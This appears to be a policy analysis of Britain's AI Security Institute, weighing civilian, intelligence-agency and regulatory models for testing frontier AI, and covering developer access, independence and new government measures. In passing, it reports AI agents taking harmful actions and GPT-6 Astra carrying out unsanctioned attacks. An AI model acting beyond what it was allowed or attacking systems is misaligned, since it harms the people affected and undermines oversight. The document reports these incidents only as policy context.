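An intelligence agency's staff know more about real attacks, but testing frontier models also requires AI researchers, who are expensive and often want to publish. AISI pays most staff up to £145,000, and The Star reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An intelligence agency would probably have found it harder to hire the 25-year-old American who leads AISI's red team, and to keep people who wanted their work to be public. A regulator faces similar competition over pay, though the AI Office can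 appoint outside experts to run tests for it.

State secrets are easiest to use inside an agency. AISI has to wait for an agency to share them, and officials may withhold something useful because they do not know that a tester needs it. Secure offices and vetted staff only partly solve this problem. A regulator is better placed to obtain companies' secrets. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, whereas AISI can only ask for them.

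Developers have reasons to be wary of giving regulators or intelligence agencies access to their models. RUSI found them reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and could use what it learned against them. A developer might also fear that an intelligence agency would conceal a weakness in its model in order to exploit it. However, Anthropic has reportedly sent engineers to help the NSA adapt Mythos, so at least one developer seems willing to work closely with an intelligence agency. But the NSA belongs to Anthropic's own government, and giving GCHQ an unreleased American model might be harder to justify in Washington. AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to get closer to the developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

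AISI is more open than an intelligence agency could easily be. It has published results that embarrassed developers and itself, including an account of the harmful actions its own agents took in July. But its record on openness is mixed. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI did not answer his committee's July request for a meeting until September, and then offered a date when MPs were away. A regulator would work under published rules, though it would have to keep many findings confidential.

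Commercial secrecy can limit scrutiny even when an outside evaluator has done the assessment. On 4 December Anthropic declined to give Byrne's committee the full version of a METR report on AI-assisted research at the company, because the redacted parts could help competitors. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) then asked for a confidential copy. This is a reasonable compromise because it would respect the company's interest and let MPs check the evidence.

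AISI's most serious difficulty is staying independent of the companies it tests. It relies on their goodwill for access to models, and might soften a critical finding to keep that access. The available evidence suggests that criticism has done little to reduce its access. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about six weeks after AISI had reported unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month after AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done in July, but this is unlikely to have been retaliation, because the company withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States.

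An evaluator inside GCHQ would depend less on developers' approval but would serve an organisation that might want to use the models. A regulator would be the most independent from developers because of its legal powers, but its independence from ministers would depend on the law that created it. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, and Andy Burnham decided when it should publish its letter to him about growing risks.

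British ministers have so far avoided giving the AI Security Institute legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The incidents of 2026 revived the question. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the companies, including whether pre-release testing should be compulsory. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

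A civilian evaluator seems the best of the three to run the tests, because it can employ AI researchers, draw on the agencies' advice and still publish its results. Its weakness is access to models, which Parliament could address by requiring developers to submit their most capable models before selling them in Britain, and by having a separate regulator enforce the rule. AISI would then remain a tester, although developers might share less with it informally if its findings could lead to penalties.

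Such a law would also have limited force against the American government. If Washington told a company not to share a model, the company might delay releasing it in Britain. That would keep an untested model off the British market, but the British government would learn nothing about its capabilities, and attackers abroad might still obtain it. British law can compel a developer to cooperate, but access also requires an agreement with the United States.

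### The AI Cabinet Committee and other new measures

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, to promote the benefits of AI while managing the risks. The agencies and AISI answer to different ministers, so the committee could help them work together by taking disputes between them, such as whether to publish a dangerous finding. The announcement did not list the committee's members or give GCHQ or the NCSC a role in it.

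10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also described £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It gave no breakdown. After the attack on the work and pensions ministry, Burnham ordered an investigation into its cause and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should also cover government services. A National Cyber Action Plan, which ministers had promised since April, was due on 9 December.

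Abroad, Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. One of its four proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20's earlier meeting in Miami. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* doubted that he would keep to his timetable, given his first four months in office. Donald Trump's opposition is probably a bigger obstacle, as he has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

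Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI can already help them with methods, training and tests of open-weight models. It would probably need the developer's permission to share what it had learned about unreleased American models, and the arrangement Narayan announced in October concerned only British testing.
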